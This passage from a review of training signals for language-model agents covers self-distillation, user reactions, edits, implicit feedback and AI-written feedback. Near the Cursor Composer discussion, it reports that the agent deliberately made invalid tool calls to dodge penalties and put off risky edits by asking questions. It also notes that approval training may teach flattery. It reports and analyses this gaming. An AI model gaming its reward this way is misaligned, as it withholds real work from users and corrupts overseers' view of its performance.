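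They also varied what the teacher received. After 60 updates, error messages alone gave 39.9%, successful attempts alone gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's instructions lowered the figure to 44.5%, because it made the teacher more likely to repeat that attempt.

SDPO relies on the model's ability to use feedback, and its advantage grew with model size. In a separate test with Qwen2.5 models, it did worse than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it was always a copy of the current student, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Freezing the teacher at the start gave 48.8%, and updating it gradually toward the student gave as much as 50.6%.

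On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%, with answers less than a third as long on average. In one chemistry example, the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model wrote 5,549, including 25 instances of "Wait", and got the answer wrong. Hübotter and colleagues consider this a gain in efficiency, though later work gives reason to worry about what the shorter answers leave out.

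### Learning from worked solutions

Many mathematics datasets contain worked solutions, which the teacher can use in place of error messages. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this method on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, receives the solution as input and scores the attempt.

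OPSD measures disagreement in the other direction, with the forward KL:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σᵥ p_teacher(v) · log( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) )

The reverse KL mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, while the forward KL mainly penalises it for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. With the forward KL, the student therefore has to spread its probability over all the teacher's likely continuations. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, the forward KL raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 updates, while the reverse KL reached 37.5%.

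Zhao and colleagues also found that stylistic words, such as the connectives between steps of reasoning, produced more disagreement than numbers and operators. A signal at every token can therefore be mostly about phrasing. To keep style from dominating the training, they capped how much any one candidate token could contribute.

OPSD used one attempt per problem and cut it off after 1,024 tokens. GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

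| Model | Before training | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, best checkpoint | OPSD, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

Only the smallest model improved much. On the other two, OPSD's lead over GRPO is under a point and depends on choosing the best checkpoint. OPSD also reduces computation by less than the drop in generated tokens suggests. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, cites measurements in which one OPSD update took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO update took 11.2. OPSD is still faster overall because it needs fewer updates.

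Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. In this experiment, Zhao and colleagues turned it on for the teacher and off for the student's practice attempts, which turned out to matter a great deal. The teacher had two advantages, the solution and the thinking mode, so the comparison with GRPO can't show which of them helped.

### Tests on problems the agent had not seen

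In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested both methods with stricter controls. They noticed that SDPO's coding experiment had trained and tested the agent on the same 131 problems. Training used half of each problem's test cases and evaluation used all of them, so a high score could mean that the agent had learned those problems rather than how to program.

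They therefore trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. They ran each method four times per model, with 200 updates per run. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

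Models trained with SDPO learned to solve the problems they practised on, including test cases they hadn't seen, but this didn't help them with new problems. The held-out half contains only about 65 problems, so the small losses on the two Qwen models amount to little or no change. The drop on the Olmo model is harder to attribute to chance. GRPO did better than SDPO on all three models, though its gains were modest.

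These results are consistent with the original measurements. SDPO beat GRPO on the training problems after 80 updates, about where Hübotter and colleagues stopped, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 updates.

The science and tool-use experiments had already used separate test questions, so Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether the gains extended to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five. On the training subject, SDPO averaged 66.1% and GRPO 67.0%. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered the average score on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. Training on tool use instead raised the other scores by 0.9 points with SDPO and lowered them by 2.1 with GRPO.

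### Taking the solution away from the teacher

To find out what OPSD's teacher contributes, Adhinarta and colleagues trained students with three kinds of teacher: one given the right solution, one given no solution, and one given the solution to a different problem. They ran each version with the teacher's thinking mode on and off. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on the competition problems with its own thinking mode off. After training, it scored as follows in the same mode.

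| Teacher's extra input | Teacher with thinking on | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The students had learned to reason at length in a mode meant for direct answers. Many even wrote the marker that closes a thinking block when none was open. The correct solution didn't help them learn this, and they did better without it. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested the students with thinking on, as in the original paper's main results, all six versions scored within a point of one another.

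The Olmo models allowed a cleaner comparison, because their thinking version is a separate model. The student gained 3.6 points when it was its own teacher and 13.8 when the thinking model was. This fits the results from ordinary on-policy distillation, where the teacher is better at the task than the student.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026) independently reached a similar result in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. They trained Qwen3 students of three sizes, using teachers with and without access to solutions. The teacher was again a thinking model and the student a non-thinking one. After 100 updates, students whose teachers had no solution were ahead by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. Only the 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. After 20 updates, students whose teachers had solutions were slightly ahead,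 so a shorter experiment would have favoured providing solutions.

Qiu and Agarwal also looked for where the solution's value was lost. The teacher could use the solution. When the 8-billion-parameter model retried problems it had failed 12 times in a row, it succeeded in none of its attempts without the solution and 58.6% of them with it. Across the three sizes, however, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution. The teacher was also better at rescuing an attempt that had already gone wrong.

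But the model couldn't reliably tell that an attempt had gone wrong. When Qiu and Agarwal asked it to judge partial attempts that contained an error, it noticed the error in only 13% to 26% of cases, even with the solution in view. The token scores were little better, since in most settings the teacher and student disagreed about as much on correct attempts as on incorrect ones.

The solution did make a difference in one setting, where teacher and student both use thinking mode. Without the solution, they are the same model with the same input, so there is no disagreement to learn from. Giving the teacher the solution raised accuracy on the training problems by 3 to 7 points, but after 100 updates, accuracy on new problems was 2 to 4 points below its starting level.

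Both studies tested models of at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and code. If larger models make better use of feedback, as Hübotter and colleagues suggest, self-distillation may work better on them. Most of the models tested were Qwen models, and Robert and Qader warn that even random training signals can raise Qwen models' scores, so the Olmo results are an especially useful check.

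### How an informed teacher can mislead

A likely cause is that the log ratio in the advantage formula measures how much the privileged information changes a token's probability, not whether the token makes success more likely. Statisticians call this log ratio pointwise mutual information, and Robert and Qader centre their explanation on it in their review.

Suppose the student is unsure of a calculation and writes "Wait" with probability 0.20. The teacher has been given the answer, so it assigns "Wait" a probability of only 0.02. The advantage is ln(0.1), or −2.30, a heavier penalty than the −1.39 for the bug in the sales script. But the student won't have the answer when it is in use, and it may need to stop and check. Training it to write as if it had the answer raises its confidence without adding to its knowledge. This may partly explain the short answers that Hübotter and colleagues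 saw as a benefit.

Researchers call this leakage because the student picks up behaviour that makes sense only with the privileged information. Robert and Qader point out that roboticists encountered this problem earlier. A self-driving car can learn from a teacher that has an exact map of the car's surroundings, because the car's camera shows much of what is on the map. But if the teacher acts on something the camera can't show, the car can't learn when to act that way.

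The student can also settle on one way of solving each problem. SDPO's teacher often works from a successful attempt, which usually follows the student's most common approach, and training makes that approach even more common. Robert and Qader cite a test in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO produced fewer distinct programs per training problem than GRPO. Less variety makes it harder for an agent to solve problems when its usual approach fails.

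Adhinarta and colleagues also measured the similarity between the direction of each method's first update and the direction that would raise reward on new problems, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17 on programming, while OPSD scored between −0.17 and −0.16 on mathematics. The self-distillation updates were far more consistent from run to run than GRPO's, but they consistently pointed in the wrong direction. However, this test covers only the first small step of training, and OPSD with a thinking teacher produced large gains for students with thinking off despite scoring just as badly.

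### Changing how the student follows the teacher

Some repairs still give the teacher the solution but change what the student learns from it. Purified OPSD, for example, reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from having the solution, and keeps the target close to what the original model would predict without it. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with thinking enabled for both teacher and student. After 100 updates, the trained models scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than the starting models on new problems, while models trained with standard OPSD scored lower than the starting models. A teacher without the solution can't produce any update in this setting, so the gain shows that worked solutions can help slightly.

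Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that using the reverse KL to move a student towards a better teacher can make the student worse.

Suppose a student agent can give an excellent answer (worth 1), a mediocre one (worth 0.5) or a bad one (worth 0). Its probabilities for the three are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, so it averages 0.35. The teacher's probabilities are 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, so it averages about 0.61. The two differ by the largest factor on the mediocre answer, which the teacher almost never gives. A small idealised step under the reverse KL changes the student's probabilities to 0.14, 0.39 and 0.47. Most of the probability that the mediocre answer loses goes to the bad one, and the student's average falls to 0.34.

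Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, raises each token's probability in proportion to the probability the teacher gives it. A step of the same size blends the two sets of probabilities, which gives 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40 and raises the average to 0.38. With a fixed teacher, the forward KL produces the same update at each token, so OPSD already had this property apart from its cap on large disagreements.

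DistIL also adds to each token's score the average disagreement between teacher and student on the tokens that follow. SDPO and OPSD compare teacher and student one token at a time, so if an early token leads the student into reasoning that the teacher would reject, the penalty may fall only on later tokens. Thinking Machines had tried counting later tokens in ordinary on-policy distillation and found no benefit, so the change may help more with some teachers than others.

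On science questions, DistIL raised Qwen3-8B's average to 76.1%, versus 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%, but Agrawal and colleagues followed SDPO's procedure and tested on the training problems, so this result doesn't address the objection about new problems. They also trained on 738 mathematics problems that a base model had failed 512 times each. GRPO learned nothing from these, while DistIL beat the next-best method on AIME 2025 by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

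### Telling the teacher where the mistake is

The other approach is to give the teacher different information. In SDPO's example, the remark "Don't include n" already identified the mistake. Given a worked solution instead, the teacher has to compare it with the student's attempt and find where the two differ, while only predicting the next token.

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. They took wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, marked the sentences that contained errors, and measured how much the teacher's predictions changed just after the first error. They then had a model compare the student's answer with the solution and write a critique quoting and explaining each mistake. The teacher scored the answer again, given the critique instead of the solution.

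The table shows results for the easier of two sets of mathematics problems. A score of 0 means the teacher reacted no more strongly to the error than to correct sentences in the same answer. Scores are measured in units of the normal variation in the teacher's reaction to those correct sentences.

| Teacher's extra input | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Olmo-3-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
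| The model's own critique | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| A critique by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The critics had the same solution as the teacher, so the difference came from writing out the comparison. On logic puzzles, a critique also made the teacher much more likely to follow an error with a word such as "Wait" or "But". The worked solution had no such effect. A teacher with a critique could therefore encourage the checking that other informed teachers suppress.

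Robert and Qader describe training results that support the same conclusion. In one study, a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones beat OPSD with a worked solution by 5.3 points. In another, where a stronger model taught a weaker one, step-by-step hints led to a score of 71.3%. Showing the teacher the final answer led to 59.5%, below the 63.0% for no extra information.

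Maniparambil and colleagues also report early training results, including a useful signal for GRPO on problems where every attempt had failed. Their strongest results depend on critiques from GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than any of the students, so they still rely on the better teacher that self-distillation was meant to replace. GPT-5.2 found an error in 57% to 67% of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers, whereas Qwen3-1.7B found errors in about a fifth when it criticised its own.

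## Learning from what users do anyway

A critique from a stronger model takes computing time, and a comparison or a correction takes somebody's attention. Users of a deployed agent already examine its output for their own reasons. A shopkeeper who receives the sales script with `range(1, 12)` in it may change the `12` to `13`, ask why December is missing, or delete the script. Each reaction is evidence about the script, and nobody had to hire the shopkeeper to get it. Supporters of implicit feedback argue that it costs less per label than any other signal and is the only one that grows by itself as more people use an agent.

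Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that labels from users are also more realistic. Paid annotators give their opinions on isolated questions in unnatural settings, they say, while users reveal what they want while doing their own work.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor trains the Tab model in its code editor on users' reactions. The model tries to predict a programmer's next edit after every keystroke. If it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. Even if only one request in ten led to a visible suggestion, users would produce 40 million labels a day. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took about four seconds per comparison, and at that speed people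 would need about 44,000 hours to produce as many.

To turn reactions into learning, Cursor gives each one a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

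A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and train a small filter to hide doubtful suggestions. Jain and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub's Copilot that found such a filter, which used 11 inputs and hid anything that scored below 15%. Cursor changed the model because the model already represents the code in far more detail than a handful of inputs can. But a policy-gradient update needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and wait for users to react. In 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

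Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. The model would then have learned mainly when not to interrupt, which is useful but narrower than learning to write better code.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it. In Cursor's A/B test, which compared two versions on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent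 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These effects are small and were published without sample sizes or margins of error. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches. They accept the noise because the alternative is to simulate users, which they consider much harder than simulating a computer.

### Follow-up messages

A user's complaint can contain the correction, which makes it more informative than an acceptance, which carries at most one bit. To find out how often users supply corrections, Jin and colleagues had a language model sort the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Opening requests made up 27% of users' messages and new requests another 40%. In 26.5%, the user asked again and gave some feedback, such as a clarification. Another 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1.25%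 expressed praise.

Jin and colleagues turn the messages with feedback into comparisons:

1. The model rewrites its earlier answer in the light of what the user said next.
2. A reward model discards the rewrite if it scores lower than the original, and a second filter removes pairs of poor quality.
3. Training treats the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model. It gives an answer y to a request x the score

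R(y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β sets the scale. An answer's score rises when training makes the answer more likely than it used to be, so the policy can raise the predicted probability of the user's choice only by favouring the rewrite over the original. The input x also contains a "persona", a summary of the user's tastes that a model writes from earlier conversations.

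To test this, Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The judge preferred Llama's answers in 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. But a version that rewrote its answers without seeing the users' feedback or its own first attempts reached 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on what the users had said. In a small human study, ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, which supports the overall gain but doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

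The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so a complaint in the training data may concern a fault that the new reply doesn't have. This mismatch could make real feedback look less useful than it is.

For requests without a follow-up, Jin and colleagues had the model write 64 answers and a reward model rank them based on the user's persona. The judge preferred the trained model's answers for their fit with the user in 61.0% of cases, compared with 52.7% when the reward model didn't see the persona. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test that isn't tailored to particular users, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 77.9% and 77.0%.

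### Splitting a reply into a verdict and a direction

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an agent while people are using it. OpenClaw is a personal agent that works on the user's computer. A judging model extracts two things from whatever follows each of the agent's actions, such as the user's reply or a program's output.

The judge gives a verdict of +1, −1 or 0, decided by majority over several votes. "Thanks, looks good" counts as +1, and a user having to ask again counts as −1. The direction is a short hint, which the judge writes only if the reply contains a usable correction, such as "You should have checked the file first". The verdict serves as a reward for the whole action. The same model also rescores the action with the hint in view, much as in SDPO, which provides a target for every token. Training adds the two losses.

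In the experiments, another language model simulated three users: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed marking, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. None of them stated their preference in the opening message. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions it took for the agent's first reply to meet the user's wishes three sessions in a row, and averaged the count over five runs. They also tested Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store information about the user outside the model's weights.

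| What the agent learned from | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Stored notes (Cognee) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints give the agent a target at every token, but they were the slowest signal on their own because many replies contain no correction. They helped when verdicts covered the replies without corrections. When the judge offers several hints, Wang and colleagues pick the one that keeps most of the model's likely next tokens likely. With a larger model, picking a hint at random instead raised the average from 12.5 sessions to 16.1, slightly worse than using no hints.

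For a single user, training was no faster than keeping notes. It was faster only when three users shared a model, perhaps because their wishes were related. The wishes were also very easy to detect, such as bold text, replies under 100 tokens and phrases like "well done!", and simulated users are far more consistent than people.

*UserRL* (2025), which trains agents in eight environments with simulated users, found that scoring a whole conversation worked better than giving its turns different scores. This is some evidence against judging every reply. Wang and colleagues, however, found that adding a verdict on every step to the outcome reward raised a tool-calling agent's score from 0.19 to 0.25, and that of an agent operating a graphical interface from 0.31 to 0.33. The evidence for those verdicts came from software rather than people.

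### Preferences behind an edit

When the shopkeeper changes `12` to `13`, the edit locates the error and supplies the replacement, as a paid correction would. But people also edit text that contains no mistake, because they want it shorter or less formal. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, try to recover the taste behind such changes. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

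1. The agent writes a text, and the user edits it before using it.
2. If the edit is more than minimal, a language model describes in words the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the agent's instructions.

The model's weights never change, which avoids training a separate model for every user. The user can also read the inferred preference and correct it. Gao and colleagues measure the user's effort by edit distance, the number of tokens the user has to insert, delete or replace.

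Over 200 documents, with GPT-4 playing the user, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the user's editing effort by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A writer that knew the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. The simulated user's preferences varied by type of document, with bullet points for encyclopaedia articles and a playful story for news, for example. Methods that inferred a single preference for all documents therefore left the user with more editing to do on summaries than if the agent had learned nothing.

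In a small human evaluation, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries. In about three quarters of the pairs, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the best rival method.

### Faces, brain signals and gaze

People also react to agents without typing anything. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the examples of scowling at robot vacuums and rebuking automatic doors. Such reactions take no extra effort from the user, but the researchers expect them to carry less information per unit of time than deliberate feedback.

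Researchers filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers knew that their pay depended on the taxi's score, but nobody asked them to teach it. Free software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from ordinary video, and a neural network learned to predict the taxi's most recent reward from this data. The network's input included nothing about the taxi itself, so it could in principle work on other tasks.

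Even people found the faces hard to read. Six of the authors watched the recordings, with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the three kinds by value. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The six averaged 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. The best scored 0.57 and the worst did worse than chance. The network did better than chance on episodes held out from training.

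In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi outperformed a random policy in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up assigning the highest probability to the right kind of behaviour. The network also ranked eight attempts by a robot arm at sorting cans, with a τ of 0.70, but only after pooling the reactions of 14 people. All the viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to look at, whereas at home a frown might be a reaction to something unrelated, such as an email.

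Brain signals avoid some of this ambiguity because they can be tied to the moment a person notices an error. Scalp electrodes can detect the brain's characteristic electrical response, called the error-related potential, within a fraction of a second. The response is faint, so a decoder often misreads a single event. If it were wrong a quarter of the time, each event would carry at most 1 − H(0.25), or about 0.19 bits, and the agent would need more than five events to match one reliable key press. Users who can press a key might prefer that to wearing an electrode cap.

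Gaze is easier to record, with an eye tracker or a good camera, but it shows what people are looking at more clearly than whether they like it. It could help with credit assignment, for instance by showing which object someone was frowning at. Cui and colleagues suggest combining facial reactions with gaze and gestures to improve predictions.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

An agent can also learn from what people did before it arrived. In the standard example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the robot were rewarded only for reaching the door, it would break the vase. But Alice has lived in the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. As Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* explains, if she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it already. And if she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked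 it over on one of her trips to the door.

Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot assumes that the state it finds, s₀, is the result of a person pursuing an unknown reward θ for T steps. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | s₀) ∝ P(θ) · Σ P(history | θ)

where the sum covers every history of T steps that ends in s₀. Suppose that the robot starts with three equally likely ideas about Alice and believes that she has crossed the room ten times.

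| Alice's attitude | Chance that she breaks the vase on one crossing | Chance that it survives ten | Robot's belief on finding it intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it intact | 1% | 90% | 89% |
| Doesn't care | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Wants it broken | 90% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The robot therefore walks around the vase. If Alice had moved in that morning and crossed the room once, the robot would assign a probability of only 52% to her wanting the vase intact. If she had never crossed the room, the probability would stay at 33%, because she would never have been at risk of breaking the vase.

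The inference is stronger when the current state took work to produce. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that somebody wants apples picked, because someone had to put them there. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which nobody builds without caring about it. Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm in small environments that they had designed to show its properties, and found that it could infer side effects to avoid and preferences about how a room should be organised.

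The method requires the robot to know roughly how long Alice has been there, what she could have done, and that vases break easily and don't mend themselves. Small errors in these assumptions can produce large errors in the inferred reward. The robot also has to allow for things that Alice wanted but never got round to. Dusty shelves, for example, more likely mean that she was busy than that she likes dust. And if a previous tenant arranged the furniture, the arrangement reflects that tenant's wishes rather than Alice's.

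*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, the 2021 paper behind the AIhub article, states that summing over every possible history is feasible only in grid worlds. It uses a learned encoding of the environment's features to handle more complex tasks. The paper calls this source of information "effectively free". It is also limited, because the robot finds the room untouched only once, and after that the room partly reflects the robot's own behaviour.

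### Silence and continued conversation

Alice's inaction is informative only because the robot can work out what she would otherwise have done, which a coding assistant usually can't do for a programmer. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection whenever the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It therefore also records a rejection when the programmer is still reading the suggestion or has stepped away.

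Such errors don't average out. Suppose a quarter of the programmers who want a suggestion fail to press Tab in time. The recorded acceptance rate is then three quarters of the true rate, so a model with a 25% threshold will hide every suggestion that fewer than 33% of programmers want. TAMER's designers avoided this by having the agent learn nothing from a trainer's silence, but leaving out examples can also cause problems. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

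A user's follow-up messages are hard to interpret. Someone who asks "Could you provide more details?" may have found the answer thin, or may have liked it and want more. Jin and colleagues treat such messages as signs of dissatisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages in WildChat asked again with feedback, but those users could have been stuck or steadily improving a draft. A new request is also ambiguous, because users move on both when they are satisfied and when they give up. Explicit praise would resolve the ambiguity, but users repeated or refined a request 25 times as often as they praised an answer.

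Filtering can remove some of the noise. In Jin and colleagues' main test, the gain shrank from over 20 percentage points to 2.5 without filtering. But the filter was a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences, so the users' messages were useful mostly when combined with the kind of label they were supposed to replace.

### Whose reactions count, and who agreed

People who react are not a random sample of users. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 1,000 users want shorter answers and half of them say so, while the other 900 want longer answers and only 5% say so. The agent receives 50 requests for shorter answers and 45 for longer ones, so training on all of them would shift it towards shorter answers, which only a tenth of its users want. The feedback also leaves out people who have stopped using the agent.

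Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, and tested on 100 users chosen in a similar way, so their results apply to people who talk to chatbots a lot. Within that group, training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users. Personas and stored preferences reduce the influence of one user's complaints on everybody else's answers. They don't address the risk that an agent trained on approval learns to flatter or manipulate the people who give it.

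Users may also not know that their actions are used for training. Pressing Tab to accept a line of code does not mean they agree to train a company's model, and the code may belong to an employer. Shared training raises another concern because one user's feedback can affect other users. In the three-user experiment with OpenClaw, the student's complaints changed the same model that answered the teacher.

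Cui and colleagues obtained consent, but to keep the reactions natural they told participants only that they were being recorded for research, and explained the rest afterwards. They warn that somebody could use the same technique without consent, for example to infer a person's political beliefs from their face as they watch a campaign message. Telling people in advance would be fairer but would change the data. Jin and colleagues expect users to comment more if they know that a model learns from their comments. Cui and colleagues point out that such users may also adjust their reactions to steer the agent, which could be dangerous if the agent is, say, a robot in a busy hospital corridor.

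## Feedback written by other AI models

A model can judge every attempt an agent makes, whereas users react only to the work they ask for and paid labellers judge only the work someone can afford to show them. Models already grade the steps of solutions, write critiques and score tokens. Supporters of AI feedback therefore argue that human labelling time need not limit any signal, because people can write down the principles once and models can apply them to every attempt.

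### From written principles to labels

The idea took its best-known form at the AI company Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They wrote about ten principles instead, which they called a constitution. Training then went as follows:

1. A helpful model answers a request meant to provoke harm, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. Its first answer recommends an app for the job.
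2. The model criticises its answer in the light of a principle, for instance because the advice invades the neighbour's privacy, and rewrites it. It can repeat this with other principles.
3. Another model learns to give the final revised answers straight away.
4. That model writes two answers to each request, and a judging model picks the one that better fits a principle.
5. These comparisons, mixed with human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model for ordinary reinforcement learning.

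Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions, because the earlier labellers had rewarded evasive answers, while Bai and colleagues told the new evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. AI feedback also makes such changes easier, as Bai and colleagues argue, since developers who change their minds about evasiveness can rewrite a sentence in the AI model's instructions instead of collecting new labels.

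A constitution contains little information. At Ord's upper estimate of 16 bits per token, ten principles of 20 tokens each contain at most 3,200 bits, while 40,000 human comparisons could contain up to 40,000 bits. The rest has to come from what the judging model has already learned about harm.

### A direct test against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) on the same tasks. They had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, compare pairs of answers that people had already compared, then trained a small model on each set of comparisons.

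The labelling model wrote out its reasoning before giving a probability to each answer. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so Lee and colleagues asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, while the smallest model in the family did so in 56%.

| Verdict of human raters | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
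|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose summaries from the model trained on AI feedback 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, which amounts to a tie.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. The model estimate covers processing an 830-token prompt twice and generating 61 tokens of reasoning each time, at OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4. The human estimate is what Google's annotation service would have charged for 304 words. Both are rough, since PaLM 2 L made the labels and the human price leaves out training the annotators, but the gap is about tenfold, so moderate errors would not change which is cheaper.

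PaLM 2 L's labels matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with one another on 73% to 77%. These figures don't show that the model labels better than a second person would, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the original labeller was confident.

In the same experiments, Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler method that dropped the reward model and had a language model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from an agent trained with a reward model that had learned from a labeller of the same size. Direct scoring also avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from the agent's earlier answers and become outdated as its answers change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces how language-model judges spread from labelling preferences to testing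 models, and then to rubrics.

### Grading against a checklist

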